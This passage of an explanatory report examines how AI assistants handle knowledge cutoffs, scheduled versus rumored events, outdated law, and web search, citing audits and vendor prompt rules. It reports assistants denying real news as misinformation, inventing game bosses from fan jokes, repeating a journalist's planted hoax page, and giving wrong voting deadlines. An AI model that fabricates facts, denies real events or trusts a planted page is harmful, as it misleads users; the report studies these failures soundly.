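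In another task, the models had to predict a company's share price a year ahead. The researchers counted a prediction within 3 percent of the real price as leakage. The instruction reduced GPT-4o's leakage from 87 to 7 percent, but the average gap between its predictions and those of human analysts grew from about $72 to $491. The model stopped giving the memorized price but did not produce a sensible forecast instead.

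Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, also studied cutoffs set by a prompt. They counted a success when the model's answer changed to fit the earlier date. The average success rate was about 82.5 percent for factual questions, such as who was president in a given year, and about 70 percent for words that had changed meaning, such as "TikTok". It was only about 19.2 percent when an event after the cutoff affected the answer but wasn't mentioned in the question.

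One of these indirect questions is about when a scheduled event, the Tokyo Olympics, takes place. With a cutoff of 2018, the right answer is 2020, the year originally planned. An answer of 2021 relies on information about the pandemic, even though the question doesn't mention it. Reasoning models did much better on such questions. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 70 to 72 percent of them, depending on the prompt, while DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't reason at length, succeeded on 13 to 15 percent.

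A better prompt also helps. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that had models restate their cutoff in a sentence and then recall a relevant fact with its year before answering. On the indirect questions, this raised the share of correct answers from 50.5 to 66.4 percent for GPT-4o and from 61.6 to 70.2 percent for gpt-oss-120b. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step cut its score to 25.1 percent, perhaps because it recalled later events while reasoning.

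The two studies differ on how hard the task is. Given the same basic instruction, GPT-4o changed its answer to 14 percent of the indirect questions in Gao's study and 57 percent in Asai's. Asai and colleagues used only questions that all their models could answer without a cutoff, which may explain part of the difference.

They also asked whether each of 900 historical events had ever occurred, with cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event, so the right answer was always "No". Their method raised the success rate of Llama 3.3 70B from 72.0 to 89.5 percent, but a model that denied every event would score 100 percent. Like tests made up only of false premises, this test can't measure how often a model denies something that had already happened.

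Even the best of these scores are too low for researchers to rely on tests that ask a model to answer as if it were an earlier date. If a model uses later knowledge in one answer out of ten, researchers can't tell whether a good answer about an old rumor reflects caution or memory of what happened.

### Applying the law in force at the time

A legal question can require an older rule even when the model has learned the newer one. China's Civil Code took effect in 2021 and replaced several earlier laws. If a court in 2023 hears a dispute over a guarantee from 2016, the earlier law generally applies.

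Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. Half of them relied on the old laws and half on the Civil Code. A model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims and has to name the legal provisions that apply, each in the right version. The researchers compare its answer with the provisions that the court cited:

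score = provisions named in the right version / provisions named by the model, the court or both

Suppose the court cited the old versions of provisions A and B. If a model names the old version of A, the new version of B and an irrelevant provision C, it gets one of three right and scores 0.33.

The nine models included GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are newer than the models in the other studies. Using reasoning modes where available, all nine scored above 0.70 on cases under the new law and below 0.25 on cases under the old law. Applying the Civil Code where an earlier law governed accounted for 69 to 94 percent of each model's errors, weighted by the number of provisions in a case.

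When shown a provision, the models correctly identified it as old or new 88 to 100 percent of the time. They also scored above 80 percent on questions about which version applies under given conditions. More reasoning helped only some models. On old-law cases, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.02 without reasoning to 0.24 at high effort, while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed between 0.01 and 0.03 at every level.

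Hints about the law's timing were more effective. The milder of two hints raised GPT-5.4's score at high effort from 0.24 to 0.42 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from about 0.14 to between 0.47 and 0.50. Claude Opus 4.6's score at maximum effort rose only from 0.01 to 0.11. The models evidently had relevant knowledge that they did not use until the prompt drew attention to the dates.

This preference for newer law could also cause errors about laws that have not taken effect yet. If parliament passes a tax rule in November that starts in March, an assistant might apply it to a payment made in January. Huang and colleagues tested a transition that was already over, so whether models make this mistake is still unknown. This would be easy to test because the law gives an official start date.

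### Testing schedules against rumors

None of these tests separates scheduled, reported and rumored events. Known-Unknown Questions has a single category for the future. So does *Don't Just Say "I don't know"!* (2024), whose "futuristic questions" include one about the best-performing stock of 2030. The Tokyo question in Gao's study depends on a schedule, but the study doesn't compare schedules with weaker evidence.

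A test that did so would need labels with dates attached. The events from 2026 described earlier would get labels like these:

| Question | Asked on | Label | A correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does OpenAI's Astra come out? | August 20, 2026 | Announced | OpenAI has confirmed the model but given no date. |
| When does OpenAI's Astra come out? | September 10, 2026 | Past | GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3. |
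| When does GPT-6.1 Astra come out? | September 10, 2026 | Unsupported | OpenAI has announced no model of that name. |
| When does GPT-6.1 Astra come out? | October 10, 2026 | Canceled | OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it had dropped the release. |
| When does ultrafast mode get more expensive? | December 5, 2026 | Scheduled | The price doubles on March 1, 2027. |
| When does ultrafast mode get more expensive? | March 2, 2027 | To be checked | It depends on whether OpenAI kept to its schedule. |

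The labels need more than the five statuses, because an event can also be over or canceled. When an event's date passes, that should trigger a review of its label, as in FreshQA, and not an automatic change from "scheduled" to "past". Graders would have to use the label that was valid when the model answered. Otherwise, a correct answer from September 10 about GPT-6.1 Astra would look incomplete to someone grading it in October.

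The researchers would need to save the evidence behind each label and record who first made the claim. Without the original source, annotators couldn't reliably tell a reported event from a rumored one.

The scoring would have to cover the date's status (official or only reported) as well as the date itself. If a newspaper reports an October launch, the answer "October 14" is wrong, and "there is no official date" is true but leaves out the report. A grader could mark separately whether the assistant got the status right, whether it gave an unsupported date, and whether it denied a real event.

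A single average score would hide differences between statuses. If a test had equal numbers of scheduled, announced, reported, rumored and unsupported events, an assistant that always replied that no official date exists would be right 80 percent of the time but wrong on every question about a scheduled event. Separate scores for each status would show this failure.

Each status would then need enough questions of its own. For an error rate *p* and a margin of error *m*, the usual approximation for 95 percent confidence is:

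*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*m*²

A test would need about 384 questions for each event status (scheduled, reported or rumored), or about 1,150 in total, to measure a 10 percent rate of fabricated dates to within 3 percentage points. It would need more if several questions were about the same launch, because a model is likely to get those right or wrong together.

The questions would also have to be new, since a model that has learned the outcome may reveal it. Researchers could collect new events every month, ask the models about them the same day, and save the answers. Rumors would be the hardest to collect, because many last only a few weeks before a company confirms the event or people stop talking about it.

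## Does web search solve the problem?

Web search gives an assistant text from after its knowledge cutoff, so it can learn that a launch has happened or that a company has canceled it. For this to work, the assistant has to run a search, find suitable pages, judge which of them to believe, and write an answer that claims no more than those pages support. This procedure, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, can fail at any of the four steps.

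### Deciding whether to search

On January 3, 2026, US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. A little before 9 a.m. Eastern time, the magazine *Wired* asked four AI services why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured him. It used the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, along with Perplexity, a search service that advertises real-time answers.

Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* reproduces the two worst replies. ChatGPT denied the invasion and the capture, said Maduro was still in power, and blamed the "confusion" on sensational headlines and social media. Perplexity said that credible reporting did not support the premise and that any such claims probably came from misinformation. The AI critic Gary Marcus writes in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* that Claude and Google's assistant got the news right.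 Search tools could therefore already find reports of the capture that morning.

*Wired* called the wrong answers "expected behavior" because the ChatGPT version it used was trained on data that ended in September 2024. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026). When it asked ChatGPT the same question on January 5, ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the Tow Center concluded that the cause was inconsistent decisions about when to search.

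Searching takes time and computing power, so these services don't do it for every question. An automated routing system selects which questions trigger a search, and the companies don't disclose how it works. Perplexity's spokesperson told *Wired* that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and used fewer resources on it, which could have produced an answer from old data.

The retest shows that ChatGPT could answer the question without new training. It is weaker evidence that ChatGPT is inconsistent, because it compares one answer from Saturday with one from Monday, and something else may have changed in between. Marcus got a correct answer a couple of hours after reading about the failure and suspected that OpenAI had already patched it. There was also far more news coverage by Monday. To show that the routing is erratic, someone would have to ask the same question many times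 within an hour.

The Tow Center and *Wired* also disagree about who is responsible. *Wired* reminded users that chatbots are likely to be out of date. The Tow Center objected that users can't see how a service routes their questions, and that a product is defective if it advertises live search but doesn't use it for a plain question about the news. The Tow Center has the better argument, because "expected behavior" fairly describes a language model on its own, but OpenAI and Perplexity were offering a model with a search tool.

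Deciding whether to search is difficult for a model that relies on memory. It may not search when a question mentions surprising news, because the news resembles a false premise, or when a launch date has changed, because its training data already contains the old date. Developers can avoid this problem by setting fixed rules for which questions require a search.

Making search available is not enough. In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies extremism and disinformation, asked six models questions about US elections with web search enabled. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) reports that only a third of the answers without citations were accurate and complete, compared with 71 percent of all answers in English and 55 percent in Spanish. A missing citation probably means that the model did not search, although the questions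 it answered from memory may also have differed from the rest.

### Finding pages about something that doesn't exist yet

Fans waiting for news about *The Duskbloods*, a video game by the studio FromSoftware, amused themselves on Reddit by inventing enemies for the game and writing guides to defeating them. In July 2026, before the game's first public test, a writer for the gaming site Kotaku asked Google which bosses (major enemies) were the hardest.

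Walker (2026), in *Want Tips For Duskbloods Bosses?*, reports that Google's AI named three bosses although FromSoftware had not released any boss names. It described the arena for one of them, the "Dawn-Eater Abomination", as too cramped. When Walker claimed to be stuck on the second stage of that fight, the AI recommended luring the smaller enemies to a narrow staircase. All of the answers cited the Reddit forum where fans were posting made-up details.

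ISD calls a topic with little authoritative information a "data void." Unannounced products are often data voids, because the company publishes nothing about them while anyone else can write anything. A search tool still returns the closest matches it can find, which were jokes in the case of *The Duskbloods*.

The wording of the question can make this worse. Pages that match "hardest bosses in The Duskbloods" tend to be by writers who pretend to have played it. Similarly, a search for the launch time of an invented GPT-9 would favor pages that assume there is a launch. Seven chatbots tested before the US midterm elections of November 2026 showed a related effect. They generally turned to less trustworthy sources when a question repeated an opponent's criticism of a candidate, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary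 of reporting by the US broadcaster NPR.

Assistants sometimes pick a poor source even when official ones exist. For *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), *The Washington Post* asked six chatbots to write voter guides for addresses in every US county. For an address in Burke County, Georgia, ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district, repeating an error from a small site that it cited. The site labels much of its content as AI-generated, and its owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", was surprised that ChatGPT had used it.

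### Judging what the pages claim

In February 2026, the BBC reporter Thomas Germain tested how easily one page could fool an assistant by publishing an article on his own website that ranked the best technology journalists at eating hot dogs. It put him first, with seven and a half hot dogs at a South Dakota contest he had made up. Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, as he recalled in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. Claude did not repeat it, but according to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, it was unclear whether Claude had recognized the hoax or hadn't picked up the page yet.

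Almost nobody else had written about the subject, so the assistants had nothing to compare the article with. They could still have noticed that the claim rested on one page and that its author was praising himself. Germain says businesses exploit the same weakness. He cites a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind, and about 44 percent of its answers cited a blog post by a company that had ranked itself first.

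The assistants did better once others had written about the hoax. Gizmodo later found that Google's summary no longer named any champion. ChatGPT first made up a hypothetical ranking of well-known technology journalists, but when pressed for real information, it traced the story to a single misleading or humorous source. A product rumor may never be corrected this way, since journalists rarely investigate a launch date posted on a forum and companies often don't comment.

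Google's AI Overviews have also made the opposite mistake, calling the real game *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7* fake, according to Firstpost. The article doesn't date the error or say whether Google corrected it, so the cause is unclear. The search may have returned nothing recent, or the model may have rejected what it found, as Gemini 3 did when it treated real news as fiction. Making the system less likely to accept claims on web pages might have prevented the answer about *The Duskbloods*, but it could also produce more denials of real games.

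A page from a trustworthy source can also be out of date. In ISD's test, government sites accounted for 60 percent of the citations in answers to ordinary voter questions, and the mix of sources had no clear relationship with accuracy. The two most accurate models were GPT-5.5, which took 95 percent of its citations from government sites, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which took 38 percent.

In Arizona, for example, voters have a few days to fix the problem if officials can't verify the signature on a mail ballot. Five of the six models gave the older deadline of five business days after Election Day, which a temporary law replaced with five calendar days for elections through 2026. The election was on Tuesday, November 3, so the deadline was November 8, but under the older rule it would have been November 10.

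One of those models, Meta's Muse Spark, also gave August 4 as the date of Arizona's primary, which the state had moved to July 21 earlier in the year. A voter who relied on that answer would have been two weeks late. In both errors, the wrong date had once been official but had since been replaced. To choose correctly, an assistant needs to know when each page appeared and whether a later one replaced it. De la Fuente and colleagues advise election offices to check their own sites for stale pages and old PDF files, since assistants can use these in their answers.

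### Going beyond the evidence

An assistant can find good pages and still make claims that they don't support. This is hard to measure with real news, because the answer may already be in the model's training data. *NEOQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using invented news. GPT-4o wrote 15 fictional timelines of ten events each, with made-up people and organizations, and 1,800 news articles about those events.

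A model receives a set of these articles and a question with seven options: the correct answer, five wrong ones and "unanswerable". Many questions require combining two facts. In one timeline, one article reports that a blogger, Selvia Renek, wrote an investigation, and another reports that she doubted whether a new certification program would be robust enough. The question is what the investigation's author doubted about the program.

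The researchers then made the questions unanswerable by removing an article with a necessary fact, changing the question so that it contradicted the articles (for example, by asking what Renek had questioned about the program's cost), or adding details that the articles neither confirmed nor denied. The table shows how often models chose the correct option, which was "unanswerable" in the last three columns. Random guessing would score 14 percent.

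| Model | Both facts present | A fact missing | Question contradicts the articles | Question adds unsupported details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 MoE | 82.9% | 16.5% | 13.4% | 6.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.5% | 26.7% | 16.2% | 21.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 76.3% | 44.9% | 42.8% | 32.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 79.4% | 41.7% | 38.6% | 26.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (sample of 499 questions) | 88% | 25.3% | 15% | 15% |

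GPT-4 Turbo was the best of these at answering the two-fact questions that had an answer, but it recognized few of those that had none. The researchers combined both abilities in one score, where *A* is accuracy on answerable questions and *U* is accuracy on unanswerable ones:

score = 2*AU*/(*A* + *U*)

A model that always or never abstains scores zero. On a scale of 0 to 100, Qwen 2.5 32B scored highest at 53.2, and GPT-4 Turbo scored 42.4.

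The most revealing errors occurred when the fact linking two articles was missing. For example, a model might be able to read what Renek doubted but not that she wrote the investigation, so it would have no grounds for connecting the two. The models often gave the original answer anyway, and this accounted for 70 to 91 percent of their errors on such questions.

A similar shortcut could lead an assistant to give the date of a company's conference as a product's launch date, even though no page connects the product to the conference. The answer may even accurately cite one page about the conference and another about the product, though neither supports the launch date.

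When Glockner and colleagues added up to 80 irrelevant articles to the relevant ones, every model did worse. Most of the drop came with the first 20. Telling the models to reason step by step improved some overall scores and lowered others.

These models are now old, and most were small, so current assistants may do considerably better. The answers to the invented questions were also partly guessable. Without any articles, GPT-4 Turbo chose the right answer to 54 percent of the two-fact questions when it had four options, more than twice the rate expected from random guessing. A model may be less likely to choose "unanswerable" when it can guess the answer. Launch dates are often guessable too, so the test may be fairly realistic in this respect.

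### How often do answers go wrong?

The largest audit of news answers is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages.

AI assistants misrepresented the news in 45 percent of their answers, according to beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content*. Twenty percent of the answers had major accuracy problems, including made-up details and outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The results were somewhat better than in an earlier BBC study, published in February 2025.

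These figures combine several kinds of error, so they don't measure how many answers were wrong because a fact had changed. They are also more than a year old. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no 2026 edition seems to have appeared so far.

The 2026 midterms provided newer evidence that is more relevant because election days and registration deadlines are scheduled events. Government offices publish these dates online, so search should have worked here if it worked well anywhere.

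The test that NPR covered in November 2026 used real voters' questions. The consulting firm Dewey Square Group ran it for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9 percent of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated, and 5.9 percent contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with about a quarter of Copilot's and about a tenth of ChatGPT's. If each of the seven chatbots answered the same number of questions, the other four averaged about 7 percent. For one district in Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines later than the real ones.

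Anthropic responded that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, which developers use to connect their software to a model. Some of Claude's safeguards may therefore have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had found Claude's answers from the API and the website comparable.

Anthropic's explanation is plausible. The company recently arranged for the organization Democracy Works to supply official voting information to conversations on Claude's own website, and a test through the API might not include that. But the nonprofit's comparison addresses this point, and Bot Mutiny reports Anthropic as saying only that safeguards "may" have been missing. Settling the matter would require comparing both versions' answers to each question.

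ISD's test has the same limitation, since ISD accessed five of the six models through APIs. Of the answers to ordinary English questions, 6 percent were outdated, another 6 percent were inaccurate in other ways, and 16 percent were correct but incomplete. The outdated and inaccurate answers add up to 12 percent, close to the 13.9 percent in October's test, even though the questions and most of the models were different.

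GPT-5.5 answered 89 percent of the English questions accurately and completely, compared with 61 percent for Muse Spark. In 36 of its answers, DeepSeek V4 Pro treated 2025 as the current election cycle. ISD chose its ten states partly because their rules had recently changed or were being challenged in court, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be nationwide. ISD also asked each question only once, and the same model sometimes got a rule right in one answer and wrong in another. States United's *AI and Elections*, which tested ChatGPT and Google's AI before the midterms, also found inconsistent and incomplete answers, although accuracy was improving.

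The *Post*'s voter guides show how a low error rate can mislead. The chatbots failed to name the voter's congressional district in 48 percent of the guides and named the wrong one in 22 percent of the rest, so they got the district wrong in about 11 percent of all the guides and right in about 41 percent. ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity made the fewest mistakes, but mainly because they usually gave no district. A voter's district is public information, so leaving it out did little to help the voter.

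### Which errors does search remove?

Search works best against stale answers and denials of real events. If a company released a product after the model's cutoff, the announcement is usually online, and an assistant that reads it can stop claiming that the product doesn't exist. The gain can be large, as it was for GPT-4 on FreshQA. Search can also correct an old schedule if the newer page turns up and the assistant recognizes it as newer.

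Unannounced dates are harder because there is no page to find. Companies seldom publish a statement that they have not chosen a date, so an assistant has to infer this from a search that finds no announcement. How much such a search proves depends on how good it is. Let *p* be the probability, before searching, that the company has published a date, and *s* the probability that the search would find it if so. After a search that finds nothing:

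probability that a date exists = *p*(1 − *s*) / (*p*(1 − *s*) + 1 − *p*)

Suppose the probability *p* that the company has announced a date is 30 percent. If the assistant checks the company's news page, where it would find an existing date 95 percent of the time, and finds none, the probability falls to about 2 percent. It can then reasonably answer that the company seems to have announced no date. If it instead runs one general search that would find an existing date only half the time, and finds none, the probability is still about 18 percent, which is too high to say flatly that no date exists.

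A search usually returns leaks, predictions and fan posts, many of which name a date. An assistant that might otherwise have made up a date can instead take an equally unfounded one from a web page and add a link, which makes the date look better supported than it is. The user can check the link, but Germain points out that people rarely click on the sources of AI answers.

### When many pages repeat one rumor

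An assistant could accept only claims that several pages report. This rule would have stopped it from relying on Germain's article alone, but it doesn't help once other sites have copied a claim.

After Germain's hoax, Katie Notopoulos of *Business Insider* tried to take his title by publishing an article that ranked her first, apparently at a later contest in Paris. The AI that Germain described kept naming him champion. He suspects this was because other pages had mentioned his claim by then, including several blog posts and his own BBC report, which explained that the claim was false. If he is right, even a debunking can strengthen a false claim, because the system treats it as another mention of the claim and doesn't take the denial into account.

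The arithmetic of evidence shows what is wrong with counting pages. Suppose a rumored October launch starts with a 10 percent chance of being true, and that an independent report of it is three times as likely to appear if it is true as if it is false. With *k* independent reports:

odds after the reports = odds before × 3ᵏ

The odds start at 1 to 9. One report triples them to 3 to 9, a probability of 25 percent. Five independent reports raise them to 243 to 9, or about 96 percent. But if four of the five pages repeat the fifth, the probability should stay at 25 percent. An assistant that counts all five as independent would present a weak rumor as nearly certain.

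To avoid this, the assistant has to trace each page's claim back to its source. That is easy when Reuters attributes a story to *Fortune* in the headline, as it did with GPT-6 Cyber. It is much harder when a site leaves out the attribution or an AI tool has rewritten the story, because the copy then looks like an independent report.

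## What should a good answer say?

An assistant has to put its evidence into words, whether it has searched the web or has no search tool. Anthropic and OpenAI have published relevant rules, and encyclopedia editors and reporters had developed their own long before AI assistants existed.

### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic publishes system prompts from its Claude apps. The newest one for Claude Opus 5, from November 9, 2026, appears in English on Anthropic's Indonesian page *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). The prompt gives the end of May 2026 as the model's knowledge cutoff and instructs Claude to answer as a well-informed person from that month would if they were talking to someone from the current date. On November 9, such a person would have missed more than five months of news.

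Anthropic adds some more specific rules:

- If an event may have happened after the cutoff and Claude can't know either way, it should say so.
- For facts that change, such as who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, note that this may be outdated, and point the user to web search.
- Claude should neither confirm nor deny a claim about later events that it can't verify without search.
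- Claude should mention its cutoff only when it is relevant, and keep caveats brief.

Older prompts contained much less about this. The table draws on the Opus 5 page and three others from Anthropic: *System Prompts*, which collects prompts up to April 2026; *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026); and *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

| Model and date of the prompt | Stated cutoff | Rule on claims about later events |
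|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3, July 2024 | August 2023 | Answer as a person from that month would |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | End of January 2026 | Avoid agreeing with them or denying them |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | End of June 2026 | Neither confirm nor deny those that Claude can't verify without search |
| Claude Opus 4.7, November 2026 | End of January 2026 | The same as for Fable 5.1 |
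| Claude Opus 5, November 2026 | End of May 2026 | The same as for Fable 5.1 |

Anthropic's November prompt for Opus 4.7 made two small but useful changes to the April one. In April, Anthropic told Claude to point out whenever it was not "absolutely certain" of something it recalled. Few memories meet that standard, so if Claude followed the rule literally, it would add a warning to nearly every answer. In November, Anthropic changed the wording to "certain". The April rule also covered every claim about later events, even one that Anthropic had confirmed in the prompt itself. Anthropic narrowed this in November to claims that Claude cannot check.

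The Opus 5 prompt describes events that the model's training data doesn't cover. Without this notice, Claude could only have told a user that it didn't know about them. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, and suspended access to both on June 12 to comply with US export controls. The Department of Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Anthropic tells Claude to confirm these events if a user asks, not to deny the suspension, and to check for newer information when it can search.

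Facts in a prompt also go out of date, so someone has to maintain them. Anthropic updated the list of current models in the Opus 5 prompt on October 30 and again on November 9. But the prompt also explains that the system sometimes redirects questions meant for Fable to Opus 5. It called this situation "very recent" on July 24 and still did three and a half months later.

The Fable 5.1 prompt has no notice about the suspension. The model's training data stops at the end of June, so it could include the suspension and perhaps the end of the export controls, but not the return of access on July 1. The model could therefore believe that Fable 5 is still unavailable.

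A rule in the same prompt applies directly to fabricated dates. If Claude states a specific figure, name or fact that it can't verify, it should say so at that point, and if it has no real basis for one, it should say that it doesn't know. Anthropic doesn't define a "real basis", but a company's habit of launching phones every September might count, in which case Claude could still name September with a warning. The November prompt for Opus 5 doesn't include this rule.

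Anthropic doesn't publish its rules for when Claude should search. For current models, Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of the prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. Other chats, including those with search turned on, use unpublished versions. The prompts don't apply to the API, so a company that builds a product on Claude has to write its own rules about dates and rumors.

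### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI last announced an update to it on August 18, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the update clarifies how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises" and adds a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The mention of unsupported premises is welcome because questions about invented launches often rest on claims that nobody can disprove.

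The first Model Spec, from May 2024, ranked the possible outcomes when an assistant is uncertain, from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking suits questions about history, but it is hard to apply to a launch that hasn't happened, because nobody can tell yet which answers are right. It also ranks a confident guess at an unannounced date highest if the guess happens to be right.

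A 2025 version added a more practical rule of thumb, to express uncertainty whenever it would or should influence what the user does. Someone about to book a flight to a phone launch needs to know that no official source has given a date, while someone merely curious about the phone needs little detail about the evidence for one.

OpenAI also gives its rules different levels of authority. In the October 27, 2025 version of its Model Spec, context alone can override a guideline, the lowest level of rule, but only an explicit instruction can override a user-level rule (OpenAI, 2025). According to thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, an earlier version made expressing uncertainty a guideline and avoiding factual errors a user-level rule. A user who writes "Just the date, please" might therefore get an answer without the usual qualifications, but the request wouldn't permit the assistant to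 make up a date.

OpenAI's models do not fully meet the goal that the Model Spec describes. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) says that the company usually writes the document for behavior zero to three months ahead, and that training can fall behind or accidentally teach something else. A rule in the Model Spec is therefore weak evidence of how ChatGPT will respond to a particular question.

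Anthropic sets a date and tells Claude what to do with claims about anything after it, while OpenAI's rules start from how confident the assistant is and what the user needs. Neither the Opus 5 prompt nor OpenAI's summary of its August update mentions rumors. When Claude can't search, Anthropic's rule produces the same neutral reply for a product already on sale, a product that one newspaper has reported, and a product that the user has made up.

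### How Wikipedia and news agencies handle the future

Wikipedia's policy *What Wikipedia is not* includes a rule about future events, "Wikipedia is not a crystal ball". An article about a scheduled event is acceptable only if the event is important enough for an encyclopedia and almost certain to take place. A future Olympics with a chosen host city qualifies. Even then, editors should not treat the date as definite until the event happens, since organizers can postpone or cancel it. The rule excludes product rumors even when a reliable newspaper prints them.

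Wikipedia's style guide also discourages words such as "recently", "currently" and "soon", because readers may see them years later. Editors write "as of December 2026" instead. People usually read an assistant's answer over a shorter period, but they also save answers, forward them and paste them into documents. Giving a date would have prevented the outdated "very recent" in Anthropic's prompt.

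News agencies can't wait until an event is certain, so their rules are mostly about sources. The *Reuters Handbook of Journalism* tells reporters to report facts, not rumors, but it makes an exception for rumors that move markets. Reporters then have to explain why prices are changing, and they should try to confirm or disprove the rumor.

The Associated Press's *News Values and Principles* sets three conditions for using an anonymous source: the material must be information rather than opinion or speculation, and vital to the story; it must be available only on condition of anonymity; and the source must be reliable and in a position to know it directly. Under these rules, a plan that a newspaper learned from several people at a company is very different from a date posted on a forum, even though both are unconfirmed.

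An assistant can borrow Wikipedia's caution about dates and the agencies' habit of telling readers where a claim comes from, but it can't adopt either set of rules unchanged. It can't call a company for comment, it has to reply even when Wikipedia would publish nothing, and its users, unlike readers of Wikipedia or the agencies, have usually heard the rumor already.

### An answer in five parts

Together, these rules suggest a pattern for answering questions about future events:

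1. State the event's status, from officially scheduled to unsupported.
2. Name who made the claim, and when.
3. Give the date only as firmly as the source does. If a company has promised "autumn", the answer is "autumn" and not "October". If a newspaper expects a launch, the assistant should not turn this into a company's plan.
4. Correct the premise if the question contains a mistake, including a partial one.
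5. Say what would confirm the event, such as an entry on the company's news page or a vote in parliament.

The first three parts of a good answer often fit into one sentence, and many questions have no mistake to correct. The order can also change, for example when someone asks when an officially scheduled event takes place and should get the date first.

Second, the assistant should name the source it actually used. If it learns of a price increase from a software directory, it should name the directory, even if the directory cites the company. The user can then judge how reliable the information is, and the assistant doesn't claim to have seen an official notice it never opened.

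#### A scheduled event

On January 29, 2026, OpenAI wrote in its release notes that it would retire the model GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. It planned no changes to the API at that time. Suppose a user asked on February 1 when OpenAI would shut down GPT-4o. A good answer would have been:

> OpenAI will retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to its release notes of January 29. OpenAI has announced no change for developers who use the model through the API.

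The second sentence corrects part of the premise, because OpenAI was removing the model from one product, not shutting it down everywhere. The short answer "February 13" gives the right date but could lead a developer to rewrite software for no reason. "I can't predict the future, so please check OpenAI's website" would be worse, because it leaves out an official date.

The wording has to change once the date has passed. On February 20, an assistant that had seen only the January notice could say that OpenAI *was due to* retire the model on February 13. The assistant would need a later source, such as OpenAI's February 13 release note recording the retirement, to say that OpenAI had retired it.

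#### A rumored product

A user who asked on June 22, 2026 when the rumored GPT-5.6 would come out could have received this answer:

> OpenAI hasn't announced a GPT-5.6. As of June 22, its documentation lists GPT-5.5 as its latest flagship. There are rumors of a new release, but I can't trace them to a named source. OpenAI would probably confirm it in its release notes.

A bad answer would have been "GPT-5.6 launches in early July", with no source for the date. Another would have been "There is no GPT-5.6", which treats the lack of an announcement as proof that the model doesn't exist.

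On July 9, OpenAI began releasing GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT. The made-up launch date would have been right, and the denial would have been wrong 17 days after the assistant gave it. The good answer needed no correction because it described the evidence available on June 22 and left open the possibility of a release.

An answer about a release may need to say who can use the product, as well as its name and release date. For example, OpenAI was making GPT-5.6 Sol available to eligible paid subscribers but not to free users. If a free user had asked on July 10 when they could use the model, "it came out yesterday" would have been true but unhelpful. The assistant should have explained that the release didn't cover free accounts.

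#### A pending law

The SAFE AI Act is a proposal in the US Congress that would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some unintended actions of their models. In early December 2026 it was a discussion draft, a text that legislators circulate before introducing a bill, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) in *Transformer*, an AI policy publication. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

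Suppose a user asks on December 5 when the SAFE AI Act takes effect. A careless assistant could add 18 months to the current date and answer "June 2028". The arithmetic is right, but the 18 months haven't begun, because Congress hasn't passed anything. A better answer is:

> The SAFE AI Act isn't law, so it has no effective date. As of December 4, 2026, it was a discussion draft in the US Congress, according to *Transformer*. As drafted, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The next step would be its formal introduction as a bill.

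This answer corrects the premise first, because the user's question assumes the law has passed. Replying only "There is no such law" would be accurate but would leave out the draft, which may be what the user has read about. The assistant also has to avoid confusing similar proposals. *Transformer* described three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

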